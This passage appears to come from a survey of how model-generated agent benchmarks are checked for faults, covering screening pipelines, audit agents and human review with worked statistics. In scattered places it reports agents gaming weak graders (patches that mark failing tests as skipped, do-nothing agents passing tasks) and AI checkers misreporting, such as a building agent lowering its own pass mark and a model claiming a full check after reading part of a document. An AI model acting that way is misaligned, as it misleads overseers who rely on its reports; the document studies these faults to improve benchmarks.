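The judge can also be wrong. On 50 tasks, Gemini-2-Flash's policy scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with those of a human annotator. In one printed example, it flags the expected behavior for mentioning a limit on payment methods and the price of insurance, neither of which is in the customer's story. An agent would normally learn both from the policy, so this looks like the judge's mistake. It also flags a new gift card that the customer never brought up, which is a more convincing criticism.

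### GroundAct, from 2,100 candidates to 1,500

GroundAct has the most complete published record of errors at each stage. A language model writes a scene from a snippet of internet text, giving each object properties such as weight and material. A finished scene has about 43 objects in four or five rooms. A model then writes tasks that should be possible in the scene, and the pipeline works out what has to change in the scene for each task to count as done. Each candidate goes through three stages of checking.

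| Stage | Candidates in | Candidates out | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs repair errors and reject what they cannot repair | 2,100 | 1,804 | 85.9% |
| People review the scenario | 1,804 | 1,518 | 84.1% |
| An agent with full knowledge of the scene has to solve it | 1,518 | 1,500 | 98.8% |
| All stages | 2,100 | 1,500 | 71.4% |

Wang and colleagues sorted the errors that the programs dealt with into five types:

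| Error type | Share of errors | Corrected automatically |
|---|---|---|
| ID mismatch | 32.4% | 91% |
| Invalid spatial relation | 28.7% | 85% |
| Conflict between a tool and its abilities | 23.1% | 89% |
| Inconsistent state | 10.3% | 94% |
| Other logical errors | 5.5% | 62% |
| All | 100% | 87.6% |

Most of these errors are inconsistencies. The model has to keep dozens of objects consistent across a long file, and it refers to some of them by the wrong name or location. To repair a mismatched ID, a program finds the object whose name is closest in meaning and accepts it if the similarity is high enough. This usually gives a working task, but the closest match may not be the intended object.

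The percentages in this table are shares of errors, not of scenarios, so they do not directly show how many candidates were faulty to begin with. It is possible to get a rough idea, though. The programs left 12.4% of the errors uncorrected, and they rejected 296 scenarios because of errors they could not correct. If each of those scenarios had at least one such error, the total number of detected errors was at least

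$$\frac{296}{0.124} \approx 2{,}390$$

which is more than one for every candidate. The errors may have clustered in the worst scenarios, so this doesn't mean that every candidate was faulty. But the generator's raw output was clearly much worse than an overall acceptance rate of 71.4% suggests, and the rate is that high only because programs repaired so much.

The reviewers rejected 286 of the scenarios that had passed the programs. Their reasons were quite different from the programs' error types:

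| Reason for rejection | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or underspecified instruction | 37.2% | 106 |
| Unsolvable (missing precondition or unreachable goal) | 31.6% | 90 |
| Object properties inconsistent with the task | 22.4% | 64 |
| Other, including edge cases and reviewers' uncertainty | 8.8% | 25 |

Ambiguity is the largest group, and the last stage could not have caught it, because an agent can solve a task under one reading even if the task has others. An agent's failures might have exposed many of the 90 unsolvable scenarios without a reviewer, but reviewers had already removed those before this stage, and the agent failed persistently on only 18 more.

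Not every rejection means the generator made an error, since the last row includes cases where the reviewers were unsure. A reviewer can also reject a task that works but tests the wrong thing, like the one with the 30 kg cabinet.

Acceptance by the reviewers also fell as the tasks became more complex:

| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explicit instruction | 91.2% (direct command) | 84.1% (explicit collaboration) |
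| Work out one thing that the instruction leaves unsaid | 85.7% (tool use), 82.3% (attribute reasoning) | 79.6% (implicit collaboration) |
| Combine several of these | 78.9% (compound reasoning) | 76.4% (compound collaboration) |

A direct command might be to put a red cup on the kitchen table. In a compound collaboration, two agents might have to repair a television, which means finding the right tool, recognizing that one agent cannot do the job alone, and coordinating the work. Reviewers rejected 8.8% of the direct commands and 23.6% of the compound collaborations. Wang and colleagues seem right to attribute the difference to the number of requirements, since each additional one gives the generator another chance to get something subtly wrong.

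This is a problem for anyone who wants to test strong models, because the most useful candidate tasks are also the most likely to be faulty. Apart from the smallest models in the comparison, models succeed on roughly 85–97% of direct commands, so these tasks barely distinguish between them. The best score on compound collaboration tasks was only 53.0%. If reviewers miss about the same fraction of faults in every category, the hardest category will also have the most faults left after review, and some of its apparent difficulty will come from those faults.

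Reviewers counted scenarios, but GroundAct scores agents on task instances. The 1,500 scenarios produce 16,592 instances, about 11 each. An error in a shared scene, such as a wrong weight, could invalidate several instances or none.

### Rates from other benchmarks

Three other generated benchmarks have published counts of the errors people found in them. SkillGenBench tests whether a model can read a code repository or a long document and write a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that a second model then follows to complete a task. The payment IDs and the Chennai example come from the other two, τ-Emotion-Bench and VoiceAgentBench.

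| Benchmark | What people counted | Share | What they examined | What happened to a faulty task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundAct | 1,518 of 1,804 accepted | 84.1% | Scenarios that programs had repaired or passed | Rejected |
| SkillGenBench | 187 of 678 kept | 27.6% | Tasks that had passed automatic tests of difficulty and solvability | Repaired and checked again, or discarded |
| τ-Emotion-Bench | 101 of 580 corrected | 17.4% | Tasks that had passed automatic verification and a trial run | Repaired |
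| VoiceAgentBench | 496 of 507 correct | 97.8% | A random sample of the dataset | Counted as an error |

The table's figures, from 2% for VoiceAgentBench to 72% for SkillGenBench, do not show how often each pipeline makes errors or which generator is more reliable, because a single batch of tasks can produce almost any of them.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate tasks and 300 of them are faulty. A program removes 150 of the faulty ones. Reviewers read the remaining 850, reject 120 of the 150 that are still faulty, and release 730 tasks, of which 30 are faulty. The generator's fault rate is 30%. The reviewers' acceptance rate is 730/850, or 86%. A perfect audit would find 96% of the released tasks correct. If the reviewers also reject half of those 730 tasks for being too easy, their acceptance rate drops to 43%, although the generator's fault rate is still 30%.

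The real benchmarks differ in all of these ways, starting with the denominator. Singh and colleagues report in their main text that people reviewed all 580 released tasks and found 101 that needed correcting, which is 17.4%. According to the appendix, however, people reviewed 884 tasks and corrected the reference solutions of 101, which would be 11.4%. The payment IDs account for 23 further edits, and in another 23 tasks the reviewers rewrote the scenario to make it harder, which is not a correction. If none of these overlap, people changed 147 tasks, or about 25% of the final set, so the rate for this one review ranges from 11% to 25% depending on what is counted.

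Singh and colleagues may also have left out sound tasks when they went from 884 to 580, so the drop can't be treated as a rejection rate. Every domain in the final benchmark has exactly 50 or 70 tasks, which suggests that they were filling quotas.

Earlier filtering determines which faults are left for people to find. τ-Emotion-Bench began with 2,266 candidates and removed more than 60% of them before manual review. SkillGenBench's first filter had almost the opposite effect, because it removed easy tasks but let through broken ones, which no model can pass. Zhou and colleagues gave each task to a strong model and sent it back for revision if the model passed at least 20% of the time without the source material, or at least 50% of the time with it. They then required the task to be passable with a reference skill, which should remove many of the broken ones. Even so, the 678 tasks that reached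 reviewers were unusually hard, and GroundAct's figures suggest that hard tasks contain more faults.

The reviewers also applied very different standards. To stay in SkillGenBench, a task had to satisfy five criteria:

- it is moderately difficult
- it has a clear specification
- a program or a well-defined measure can score it
- its test cases cover normal, edge and adversarial conditions
- its references and tests are consistent and do not leak the answer

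A task with a correct solution and a working grader would still fail if its tests covered only the ordinary case. Zhou and colleagues do not break down the 491 failed tasks by criterion, so readers cannot tell how many had a wrong answer or an impossible goal. They also sent repairable tasks back through the pipeline, and a task inspected twice may be counted twice among the 678.

VoiceAgentBench's annotators checked only whether the reference tool calls and their values were correct and faithful to the request. Much of the dataset is also simpler than the tasks in the other three benchmarks. Nearly half of its entries need only a single tool call, and only 5.2% require a chain of calls that depend on one another. Some of the English requests come unchanged from older benchmarks, and the entries in the six Indian languages are translations of model-written English requests. The 97.8% figure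 therefore reflects well on Jain and colleagues' dataset, but it is weak evidence of how often a model makes a mistake when it writes a long agent task from scratch.

A pipeline that repairs faulty tasks instead of rejecting them can have an acceptance rate near 100% however bad its generator is. Rejecting them gives a lower rate for the same faults, but avoids the risk that a repair introduces a new error.

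None of these figures comes from a frontier model of late 2026 either. Singh and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, for every generation step after the tool graphs, and Jain and colleagues used Gemma3 27B and GPT-4o-mini. Koren and colleagues' results suggest that stronger generators follow a policy more closely. I expect them to make fewer bookkeeping errors too, but I am less sure that they write fewer ambiguous instructions.

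### Which rate to ask for

Readers deciding whether to trust a benchmark's scores need its residual error rate, the share of released tasks that are still faulty after all checks. The other rates describe the process of building the benchmark. The acceptance rate, for example, depends on both how good the generated tasks are and how strict the reviewer is, so a high rate may reflect good tasks or a lenient reviewer.

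Measuring the residual error rate requires a new inspection of a random sample from the finished benchmark. The inspection should cover all four parts of the task and use written criteria for what counts as a fault. Of the four benchmarks in the table, VoiceAgentBench comes closest to this. Its check found 11 errors in 507 entries, but concentrated on the reference solutions. GroundAct has a partial substitute, in which two experts solved a sample of 100 scenarios without seeing the reference solutions. This is good evidence that those scenarios are solvable, but not that their instructions are unambiguous.

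A builder, by contrast, needs the acceptance rate at each stage to plan how many candidates to generate. At GroundAct's 71.4%, that means about 1.4 candidates for each one kept. In both cases, it helps to have the rate for each type of task. A single average for GroundAct would hide the difference between direct commands and compound collaborations, and a builder who wanted only compound collaborations would get fewer usable tasks than the average suggests.

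## Screening candidates by program and by model

Programs and models can remove many of these faults before a person reads the task. Builders usually start with the checks that use the least compute, so that fewer candidates reach the others. The checks below roughly follow that order. The main exception is that having an agent work out the answer again comes before a quick audit by a model, which uses less compute. The audit needs a finished task, while the agent can work out the answer before the question is written.

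### Replaying the task in a clean environment

An agent that builds a task works in a container, an isolated software environment that a program can recreate from a recipe. The agent changes the container as it works, for example by installing packages and editing files, so its scripts may work only there. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) checks for this at every stage of construction. Its pipeline takes a researcher's description of the benchmark, finds suitable material on GitHub and has agents turn it into software-engineering tasks. The tasks use real bugs and fixes, but models write the environments, scripts and checks.

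After each stage, a program copies the agent's files into a fresh container and runs them there. Of the 198 finished tasks, 108 (55%) had at least one stage that worked in the agent's container but failed in the fresh one. There were 170 such failures. In 82 of them, the build depended on something left over in the agent's container, and in another 47 a test script failed in the new environment. These figures exclude the 134 candidates that the agents dropped.

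The replay also tests the grader. In a bug-repair task, the test for the bug has to fail on the buggy program and pass on the fixed one. The scripts also have to accept the developers' fix and reject an empty patch. This should catch graders that reject everything, which caused most of the false rejections in VerifierBench.

Bouzenia and Pradel gave the same descriptions to Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, running on the same model. Only 10 of its 200 tasks met all seven of their criteria, compared with 180 of BenchMeUp's 198. Codex also lacked BenchMeUp's search rules and construction plan, so the whole difference can't be attributed to replay. But only 30 of the 91 Codex tasks that were complete and otherwise eligible had an environment that built, and replay is designed to catch environments that fail to build.

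A clean replay shows that the agent's checks run, but not that they are the right checks. When Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 tasks by hand, they found two in which the agent had written its own problem description instead of using the original bug report. In six others, the command that checks whether a submission is correct had a gap. For example, the command accepts a patch that marks the failing test as "skipped", because no test then fails.

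A task can also break after it passes screening. Existing tools could not use seven of the 196 packaged tasks, in some cases because outside software had changed since the tasks were built. Saving a snapshot of the container protects against such changes.

### Agents that should fail

The do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues ran on τ-bench passed 38% of the airline tasks, which would be 19 of the 50. Few checks are likely to find that many false acceptances with so little effort. The builder can't delete every task that such an agent passes, though, because an impossible request should leave the database unchanged. For those tasks, the grader needs to require more, such as evidence that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer that it could not make the change.

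Zhu and colleagues recommend checking that an automatic solver passes when it follows the reference solution, and that the environment starts clean for every task. For example, KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them. They also suggest looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents consistently fail a task that should be easy, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the difficult tasks, there may be a shortcut.

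*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger set of deliberately bad attempts. The system it describes builds coding benchmarks at Meta from code changes that engineers have already merged, and a model grades an agent's patch by comparing it with the engineers' patch. On 142 tasks, the grader always passed the engineers' own patch and never passed a patch that only added a comment, a patch from a different task, or padding of the right length. But it passed 8% to 28% of patches that contained only half of the files the engineers had changed.

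The half-finished patches are the most useful of these, because real agents rarely submit nothing. A builder who tests only the do-nothing agent would miss graders like those Zhang and colleagues found in τ²-bench, which rejected an empty attempt but accepted a nearly correct one.

### Comparing two formal descriptions

Programs can also search for contradictions inside a task, provided that its rules exist in a form a program can read. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, have a model translate the rules twice. The pipeline starts from a written manual and a list of tools. In their running example, an employee wants a monitor, and the manual forbids ordering a new one if the warehouse has it in stock. The model writes two descriptions of what the agent may do:

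1. The *checks* apply to the agent's tool calls in this scenario. The agent must check the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor, and it must not create a purchase order.
2. The *world model* gives, for each tool, the conditions that must hold before the agent calls it and what changes afterwards. For example, the agent can assign someone to fetch an item only if the item is in stock.

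The checks will become the grader. The world model exists only to test them. An SMT solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, searches for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls on which the two descriptions disagree. Write $C$ for the set of sequences that pass all the checks and $W$ for the set that the world model allows. The solver first looks for a sequence $\tau$ with

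$$\tau \in C \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \notin W$$

If the model had forgotten to ban the purchase order, for instance, the solver could return a sequence that orders a monitor already in stock. Such a sequence means that the checks are too loose or the world model is too strict. (MANTRA narrows this search to the preconditions of tools that the checks mention, since otherwise the solver turns up irrelevant disagreements.)

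The solver then takes each check $c_j$ in turn and looks for a sequence with

$$\tau \in W, \quad \tau \text{ passes every check except } c_j$$

This suggests that $c_j$ is too strict and would cause false rejections. In both cases, a model reads the sequence, identifies which description is wrong and proposes a repair. The pipeline allows five rounds of repair for the first kind of conflict, and people review whatever it cannot resolve.

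Of 703 generated tasks, 297 passed both searches. Anand and colleagues read them all and removed 12 for problems such as a check that demanded one exact string, so the final benchmark has 285 tasks, 41% of those generated. They did not review the unresolved tasks, many of which may be sound, because a conflict can come from a mistake in the world model as easily as from one in the checks. The share kept was 63% in the three domains taken from τ²-bench and 31% in the other three.

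MANTRA checks only tool calls, so it can't detect a fault in what the agent should tell a customer. It can also miss a conflict that appears only after more than 16 calls. And if the model misreads the manual in the same way both times, the two descriptions will match but both be wrong.

### Deriving the answer a second time

Much professional work can't be reduced to rules about tool calls. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) generates research tasks in finance, law, energy and medicine from public documents. One task concerns SouthState, a bank whose allowance for loan losses rose by 33% in six months. The agent has to decide whether this means the bank expects its loans to perform worse. Total loans grew by 39% over the same period, so the allowance shrank relative to the loans, and the correct conclusion is that the rise doesn't establish whether the bank expects worse performance.

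VADE checks the answer by having a second model derive it independently. The "workers" here are models with tools, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. One worker collects quotations from the documents and derives an answer, broken down into separate values and judgments. A program confirms that every quotation appears word for word in its source and repeats all the arithmetic.
2. Another worker receives the quotations, the objective and a description of each required value, but not the values themselves. It has to work them out.
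3. A third worker compares the two results item by item. It also reopens the evidence, in case both workers relied on the same wrong premise. If the task is at fault, it goes back for repair. If the second derivation is at fault, a fresh worker repeats it.
4. Only when the results agree does a model write the question, along with rules for scoring it.
5. One reviewer (also a model) sees only what the agent will see, and judges whether the question has a single answer that the agent can find. Another reviewer sees everything and checks that the question, answer and scoring rules fit together.

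Like AgentSynth, VADE writes the question last. Chen and colleagues also tried writing it first on 20 tasks. Five of those questions included a requirement that the evidence did not support and had to be corrected, compared with one when the question was written last for the same tasks.

At least 76.7% of the delivered tasks needed a repair, and the repaired tasks went through a median of two rounds. Wrong answers accounted for a fairly small share of the repairs. The second derivation exposed a fault in 5.9% of finance candidates and 16.2% of law candidates, while the reviewer who saw the whole task sent back 47% of finance tasks and 38% of law tasks at the first review.

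The most common problem was a mismatch between the question and the scoring rules, which might include a requirement missing from the question or exclude a reasonable equivalent answer. One question about power plants asked the agent to rank categories by how much they changed. The scoring rules accepted only a ranking by change in megawatts, but a ranking by percentage change also fits the question and gives a different order. This error got through several checks and was found only in the last one.

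Two reviewers with finance backgrounds then examined 186 of the finished finance tasks. Between them, they flagged 15, and one of the two rechecked those and confirmed a substantial problem in 12. The other 174, or 93.5%, were sound. In nine of the 12 faulty tasks, the scoring rules required more than the question did, which was also the most common fault during production.

The 93.5% figure depends on who reviewed the tasks. One reviewer flagged 14 tasks and the other flagged 5, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.40. Only one expert reviewed the law tasks, and that expert found a problem in 1 of 50.

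The VADE pipeline still appears to produce far fewer faulty answers than asking the model for a task directly. Chen and colleagues gave the same model the sources for 50 of the finance tasks and had it write the question, answer and scoring points in one session. Model-run checks found a faulty answer in 16 of these tasks, compared with 4 of the 50 that VADE produced from the same sources.

The second derivation can miss other valid answers because both workers see the same quotations. In one banking task, the workers agreed on an answer, but the scoring rules rejected a different one that used the figure for California. A source that the question allowed also supported the California answer, but that source was not among the selected quotations, so the second worker could not have found it. This was one of the tasks where the question was written first. Writing the question last should make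 this problem less likely, but the second worker would still see only the selected quotations.

### Audit agents

Once a task is complete, a model can read all of it and look for faults. Tu and colleagues' tool, BenchGuard, does this in a single call. The model receives the instruction, environment, reference solution and grader, along with a list of 14 kinds of defect, and works through them in a fixed order. It is prompted to ignore details that an agent could discover by looking, such as a column name, and to report choices that an agent could not infer, such as an unstated statistical threshold.

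BenchGuard has no tools, so it can use only what the prompt contains. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an audit agent, Auto Benchmark Audit, which runs in Claude Code and can open files, execute commands and read recordings of earlier attempts at the task. *AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's review with rule-based checks on the same connected parts.

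To measure recall, researchers need faults that someone else has confirmed. Experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks in BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed their own fixes, which Wang and colleagues split into 21 faults. Because people wrote both benchmarks, the results measure how well auditing works but not how often models write faulty tasks.

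| Auditor | Benchmark | Confirmed faults found | Share of findings that matched one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard with Claude Opus 4.6 | BIXBench | 13 of 24 (54%) | 39% |
| BenchGuard with five models together | BIXBench | 20 of 24 (83%) | not reported |
| Auto Benchmark Audit with Claude Opus 4.6 | BIXBench | 15 of 24 (63%) | 50% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit with Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 58% |

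These figures count only exact matches, where the auditor identified the same underlying problem. Opus 4.6 alone found between half and two thirds of the confirmed faults. The other four models that Tu and colleagues tried on BIXBench each found between 33% and 50%. BenchGuard also found 10 of 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench, but those faults came from its own audit, so that result is much weaker evidence of recall.

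The last column of the table understates precision because the lists of confirmed faults are incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers had not fixed, and judged 8 fully correct.

Combining models improves recall but leaves a lot to read. The five BenchGuard models produced 383 findings on 50 tasks, including duplicates. Keeping only the faults that at least three models found would lower recall to 46%, below that of the best single model.

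Wang and colleagues also ran Auto Benchmark Audit on a much larger set of 34,285 tasks from 168 published benchmarks. It flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The share was 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks, 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety.

The 25.7% figure counts what the auditor flagged, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the error rate of AI benchmarks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. False flags make the 25.7% figure too high and missed faults make it too low, and there isn't enough evidence to say which effect is larger. The figure also doesn't measure how often a model makes mistakes when writing tasks, since these are existing benchmarks from many sources.

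Recordings of real attempts help the auditor. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with and without recordings, adding them raised the share of tasks with a major flag by 8.5 percentage points on average. Only about half of the major problems found with recordings had also looked major from the files alone. A reviewer checked 25 of these findings on SWE-bench Verified and confirmed 23. A builder who has already run trial agents might as well give the recordings to the auditor. Compact summaries may be less useful, since Tu and colleagues found that they helped some models on BIXBench and made others worse.

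### Running models of known strength

The last check looks at the benchmark as a whole. If one model is clearly stronger than another, it should pass more tasks. Shahidi and colleagues turn this into a condition for accepting a benchmark. They sort the test models into tiers by release order and public results, and write $r_m$ for the share of tasks that model $m$ passes. For every model $a$ in a higher tier than model $b$, they require

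$$r_a - r_b \ge 0.05$$

Every model also has to score between 10% and 85%, so that the benchmark is neither too hard nor too easy. If a candidate benchmark fails, a building agent revises it and tries again. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Sonnet 4.6 scored 70% and 68%. The agent adjusted its search to favor larger code changes, which replaced 81 of the 96 tasks, and the scores moved to 67% and 59%.

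An obvious worry is that anyone who keeps revising a benchmark until the expected ranking appears will eventually get it. To address this, Shahidi and colleagues shuffled the model labels on real results, so that there was no true ranking to find, and at most 1.4% of simulated benchmarks passed within five attempts. They also tested the accepted benchmarks on configurations that had played no part in building them. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 65.8% to 60.5%, and Opus 4.7 scored 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low. I find this second test more convincing, because the shuffling experiment only redraws tasks and does not simulate an agent that makes deliberate repairs.

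A correct ranking is weak evidence that a grader works. Shahidi and colleagues tried a grader that read only the agent's description of its work, not the code. It ranked the models correctly, presumably because stronger models also write more convincing descriptions. It failed only because the scores, at 90–96%, were above the upper limit. A stricter pass mark would have lowered them, and at one setting the grader met both conditions.

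The check also misses faults that hurt every model about equally, for the same reason that IntellAgent's high correlation with τ-bench was weak evidence of how many of its tasks were sound. Engineers reviewed 30 tasks from the accepted benchmarks and rated six poor, four because the description was unclear or incomplete. They also reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and found five wrong. All five were false rejections in which the grader penalized an agent for omitting details the task had never mentioned.

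The building agent can also misread results. In an early run, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because someone had entered an invalid model name. The agent attributed this to low ability, lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60 and accepted the benchmark. The researchers later retracted that acceptance and added a rule that the agent must check whether the runs worked before interpreting a score.

### Can a model check its own work?

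In most of these pipelines, the same model writes and checks at least part of the task, so it may overlook the same thing twice. In the most direct test of this, Chen and colleagues gave an inspector the unrepaired versions of 133 answers whose faults the second derivation had exposed. The inspector was the same model with the same evidence and budget, but it could see the answer and only had to find what was wrong with it. Another inspector then read the first one's report and looked for faults again.

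Together the two inspectors found 57% of the faults. For another 11%, they suspected the right item for the wrong reason, and they missed the remaining 32% entirely. Of the 42 missed faults, 29 required a change to the core conclusion. The inspectors were good at spotting missing evidence and numerical errors. They did worst when the evidence for a coherent answer also supported a different one, missing 16 of 28 such faults.

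This suggests that a model can find many of its own mistakes if it redoes the work without seeing its earlier answer. Showing it the answer seems to make it check whether each step follows, and a plausible wrong answer passes that test. GPT-6 Astra's graders in VerifierBench failed in a similar way, because the model tested them on examples that came from the same idea as the grader. But the comparison favors the second derivation, since it includes only faults that the derivation had already found. The inspectors might have caught others that it missed.

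MANTRA's results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 wrote both the checks and the world model, and Anand and colleagues found no accepted task in which it had made the same mistake in both. If their inspection was perfect, zero cases in 297 tasks would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. It probably wasn't perfect, since a human reader may also miss a misreading natural enough for a model to make twice.

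Using a model from another company should help if different models miss different things. BenchGuard's results on BIXBench allow a rough test. The five models, two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, found 11, 9, 13, 8 and 12 of the 24 faults. If their misses were independent, the chance of all five missing a given fault would be

$$\frac{13}{24} \times \frac{15}{24} \times \frac{11}{24} \times \frac{16}{24} \times \frac{12}{24} \approx 0.05$$

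or about one fault in the whole set. In fact, all five failed to pinpoint four of them, although for three of these at least one model had pointed to the right area. So the misses overlap more than independence predicts, even across companies. With only 24 faults this is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that the models share a bias, because some faults are just harder for everyone. For a builder the effect is the same in either case, since adding more auditors helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

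It is also unclear how much of the improvement from 54% to 83% came from using different companies' models. Five attempts by one model might have found some of the same faults, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. There are some signs that the models differ. For example, only GPT-5.4 reported graders biased toward one solution, and only Opus 4.6 found a case of contaminated test data in ScienceAgentBench.

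In other cases, models found faults that people missed, such as the 12 in ScienceAgentBench and a BIXBench reference solution that drops two unmentioned samples. Model auditors seem particularly good at finding this kind of mismatch between two files, which takes more patience than expertise.

Checking tasks well seems to require more than being able to solve them. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model that is reasonably good at their finance tasks, redo 81 steps from the production of one task. Its output was usable without changes at 27 steps, compared with 57 in the original run. At one point it found that a report's cover and metadata gave different publication dates, attributed this to an upload delay without any evidence, and let the task through. At another, it read about 20,000 of a document's 25,000 characters and reported that the whole text matched.

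The strongest models do much better. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra 50 of the finance tasks that experts had reviewed, and both models found all five that the experts had judged faulty. But Fable flagged 14 tasks and Astra flagged 12, so more than half of each model's flags were false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from treating an ordinary requirement about precision or format as a fault, or from overlooking a limit that the question had already set. Rejecting every task that Fable flagged would discard nine sound tasks along with the five faulty ones, so Chen and colleagues recommend having an expert check the flags.

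## Checking candidates by hand

Checking items a model has flagged is the easiest kind of human review, because the reviewer already knows where to look. Finding the faults that programs and models missed requires a fuller procedure, and its details affect which faults reviewers catch. GroundAct, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, has an unusually complete published protocol, so each of its choices can be examined in turn.

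### Who reviews, and how they qualify

Wang and colleagues recruited five graduate researchers who had worked on robots or simulated agents for at least two years. Relevant background matters because many faults look normal to an outsider. For example, someone who has never read an airline's policy won't object to a refund that the policy forbids.

Training took four hours. Trainees spent an hour and a half on concepts such as physical constraints, an hour learning the software, and another hour and a half judging 20 practice scenarios and discussing them as a group. Two senior researchers had already judged these scenarios independently. Trainees could start real work only after reaching a kappa of 0.75 against the researchers' labels, and those who fell short got more training.

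The threshold is high, and with only 20 practice scenarios, a single lucky guess can decide whether a trainee passes. Suppose each scenario has a single label, sound or faulty. If ten are faulty, a trainee who makes two mistakes has a kappa of 0.80 and passes, while one who makes three has 0.70 and fails. If only four are faulty, which is closer to the share that reviewers later rejected, a trainee who makes two mistakes fails. A builder who copies this design should keep some fresh scenarios for second attempts, since trainees may remember the answers. Trainees also lose marks for noticing faults that the senior researchers missed, so the test can't correct the senior researchers' oversights.

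Builders can also test reviewers on the work itself. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auto-Features* for a collection of car adverts, which is not an agent benchmark. Students linked phrases in each advert to the manufacturer's list of features, and the researchers compared each student's links with a model's and, where possible, with other students'. Two of the 44 annotator accounts had kappas with the model of 0.03 and 0.23, and the researchers removed them. This check takes little effort, but it penalizes reviewers who are right where the model is wrong, and builders want to keep those reviewers. The researchers guarded against this by reading every affected record themselves.

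Reviewers don't all need the same expertise. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 405 investigations into natural disasters that people and agents built together. Six doctoral-level experts set the scientific questions and approved the scoring, while twenty undergraduates checked sources, redid calculations and reviewed the scoring items a second time. Agents searched for ambiguities and alternative calculations, but the experts decided which of the resulting checks should count.

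### What reviewers see, and whether they run the task

GroundAct's reviewers worked from a single screen that showed the rooms, the objects with their weights and materials, the agents and the instruction. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario:

| Criterion | What the reviewer has to decide | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction clarity | Does the instruction settle the goal, the objects and the actions without outside knowledge? | 0.88 |
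| Physical feasibility | Do all the necessary actions respect weight limits, access, tools and materials? | 0.82 |
| Solvability | Can some sequence of at most 25 steps reach the goal? | 0.79 |

Solvability probably scored lowest because it is the only question that reviewers can't answer by inspecting what is on the screen. They can judge clarity by reading the instruction, and much of feasibility by comparing numbers, such as an object's weight and an agent's limit. To judge solvability, they have to find a complete route in their heads through a scene with about 43 objects, or be confident that no route exists, and they spent an average of only three to four minutes on each scenario. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, and cite it as a reason for having an agent solve every scenario that the reviewers accepted.

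That later check can remove an unsolvable scenario that reviewers accepted, but solvable scenarios that both reviewers rejected never reach it. Running the agent first would avoid losing them, because people would need to judge solvability only where the agent failed. But reviewers who know that an agent has succeeded may look less critically at everything else.

In EarthVerse, an agent replays every candidate task, and people then confirm that a program regenerates the stored answers and that the question, solution and scoring rules all refer to the same quantities. If anything doesn't match, the task goes back to be rebuilt. A reviewer who only read the task, without running it, would be unlikely to notice a fault like the one in MedAgentBench, where a tool reports that it has written to a patient's record but writes nothing.

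GroundAct's three questions also do not fully test the grader. The solvability question covers whether a good attempt can succeed, so it may expose some false rejections, but no question covers whether a wrong outcome would fail. A builder could add a fourth check, in which the reviewer describes a plausible bad attempt and runs the grader on it.

The software highlighted the target objects, required actions and constraints in each instruction. This presumably speeds up reading, but a smaller worry is that it could make an instruction look clearer to a reviewer than to an agent that gets plain text. Both reviewers of a scenario saw the same highlighting, so it may also have contributed to the high agreement on clarity.

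### How many reviewers, and how they settle disagreements

Two randomly assigned reviewers judged each scenario independently. A scenario was accepted only if both answered yes to all three questions. A reviewer who answered no had to write down why.

The unanimity rule lets through fewer faulty tasks than a majority vote but rejects more sound ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faulty tasks and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers must both accept a task, $0.2^2$, or 4%, of faulty tasks get through and $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%, of sound tasks are lost. A majority vote of three would lose less than 1% of the sound tasks but let through about 10% of the faulty ones. Losing sound candidates is tolerable when a model can write more, so unanimity suits generated benchmarks better than small sets of hand-written tasks. In practice, reviewers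 tend to miss the same subtle faults, so the true share of faulty tasks that get through under unanimity will be higher than 4%.

The reviewers disagreed on 204 of the 1,804 scenarios (11.3%). A senior researcher settled these by working through each one in the simulator, so the slow method was used only where it was most likely to matter. Presumably the researcher could overrule a single rejection, in which case acceptance did not strictly require unanimous approval.

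Wang and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.84, which is hard to square with 204 disagreements. Suppose that in all 204, one reviewer accepted the scenario and the other rejected it. Then $p_o$ is 0.887. If each reviewer accepted 84% of scenarios, matching the final acceptance rate, they would agree by chance 73% of the time, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.887 - 0.73}{1 - 0.73} \approx 0.58$$

Even if reviewers had accepted half the scenarios, which is about the most favorable case, kappa would be only 0.77. The 204 may include scenarios that both reviewers rejected for different reasons, which would reconcile the figures. A builder should publish the number of split verdicts as well as kappa so that readers can check one against the other.

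### People and agents reviewing the same tasks

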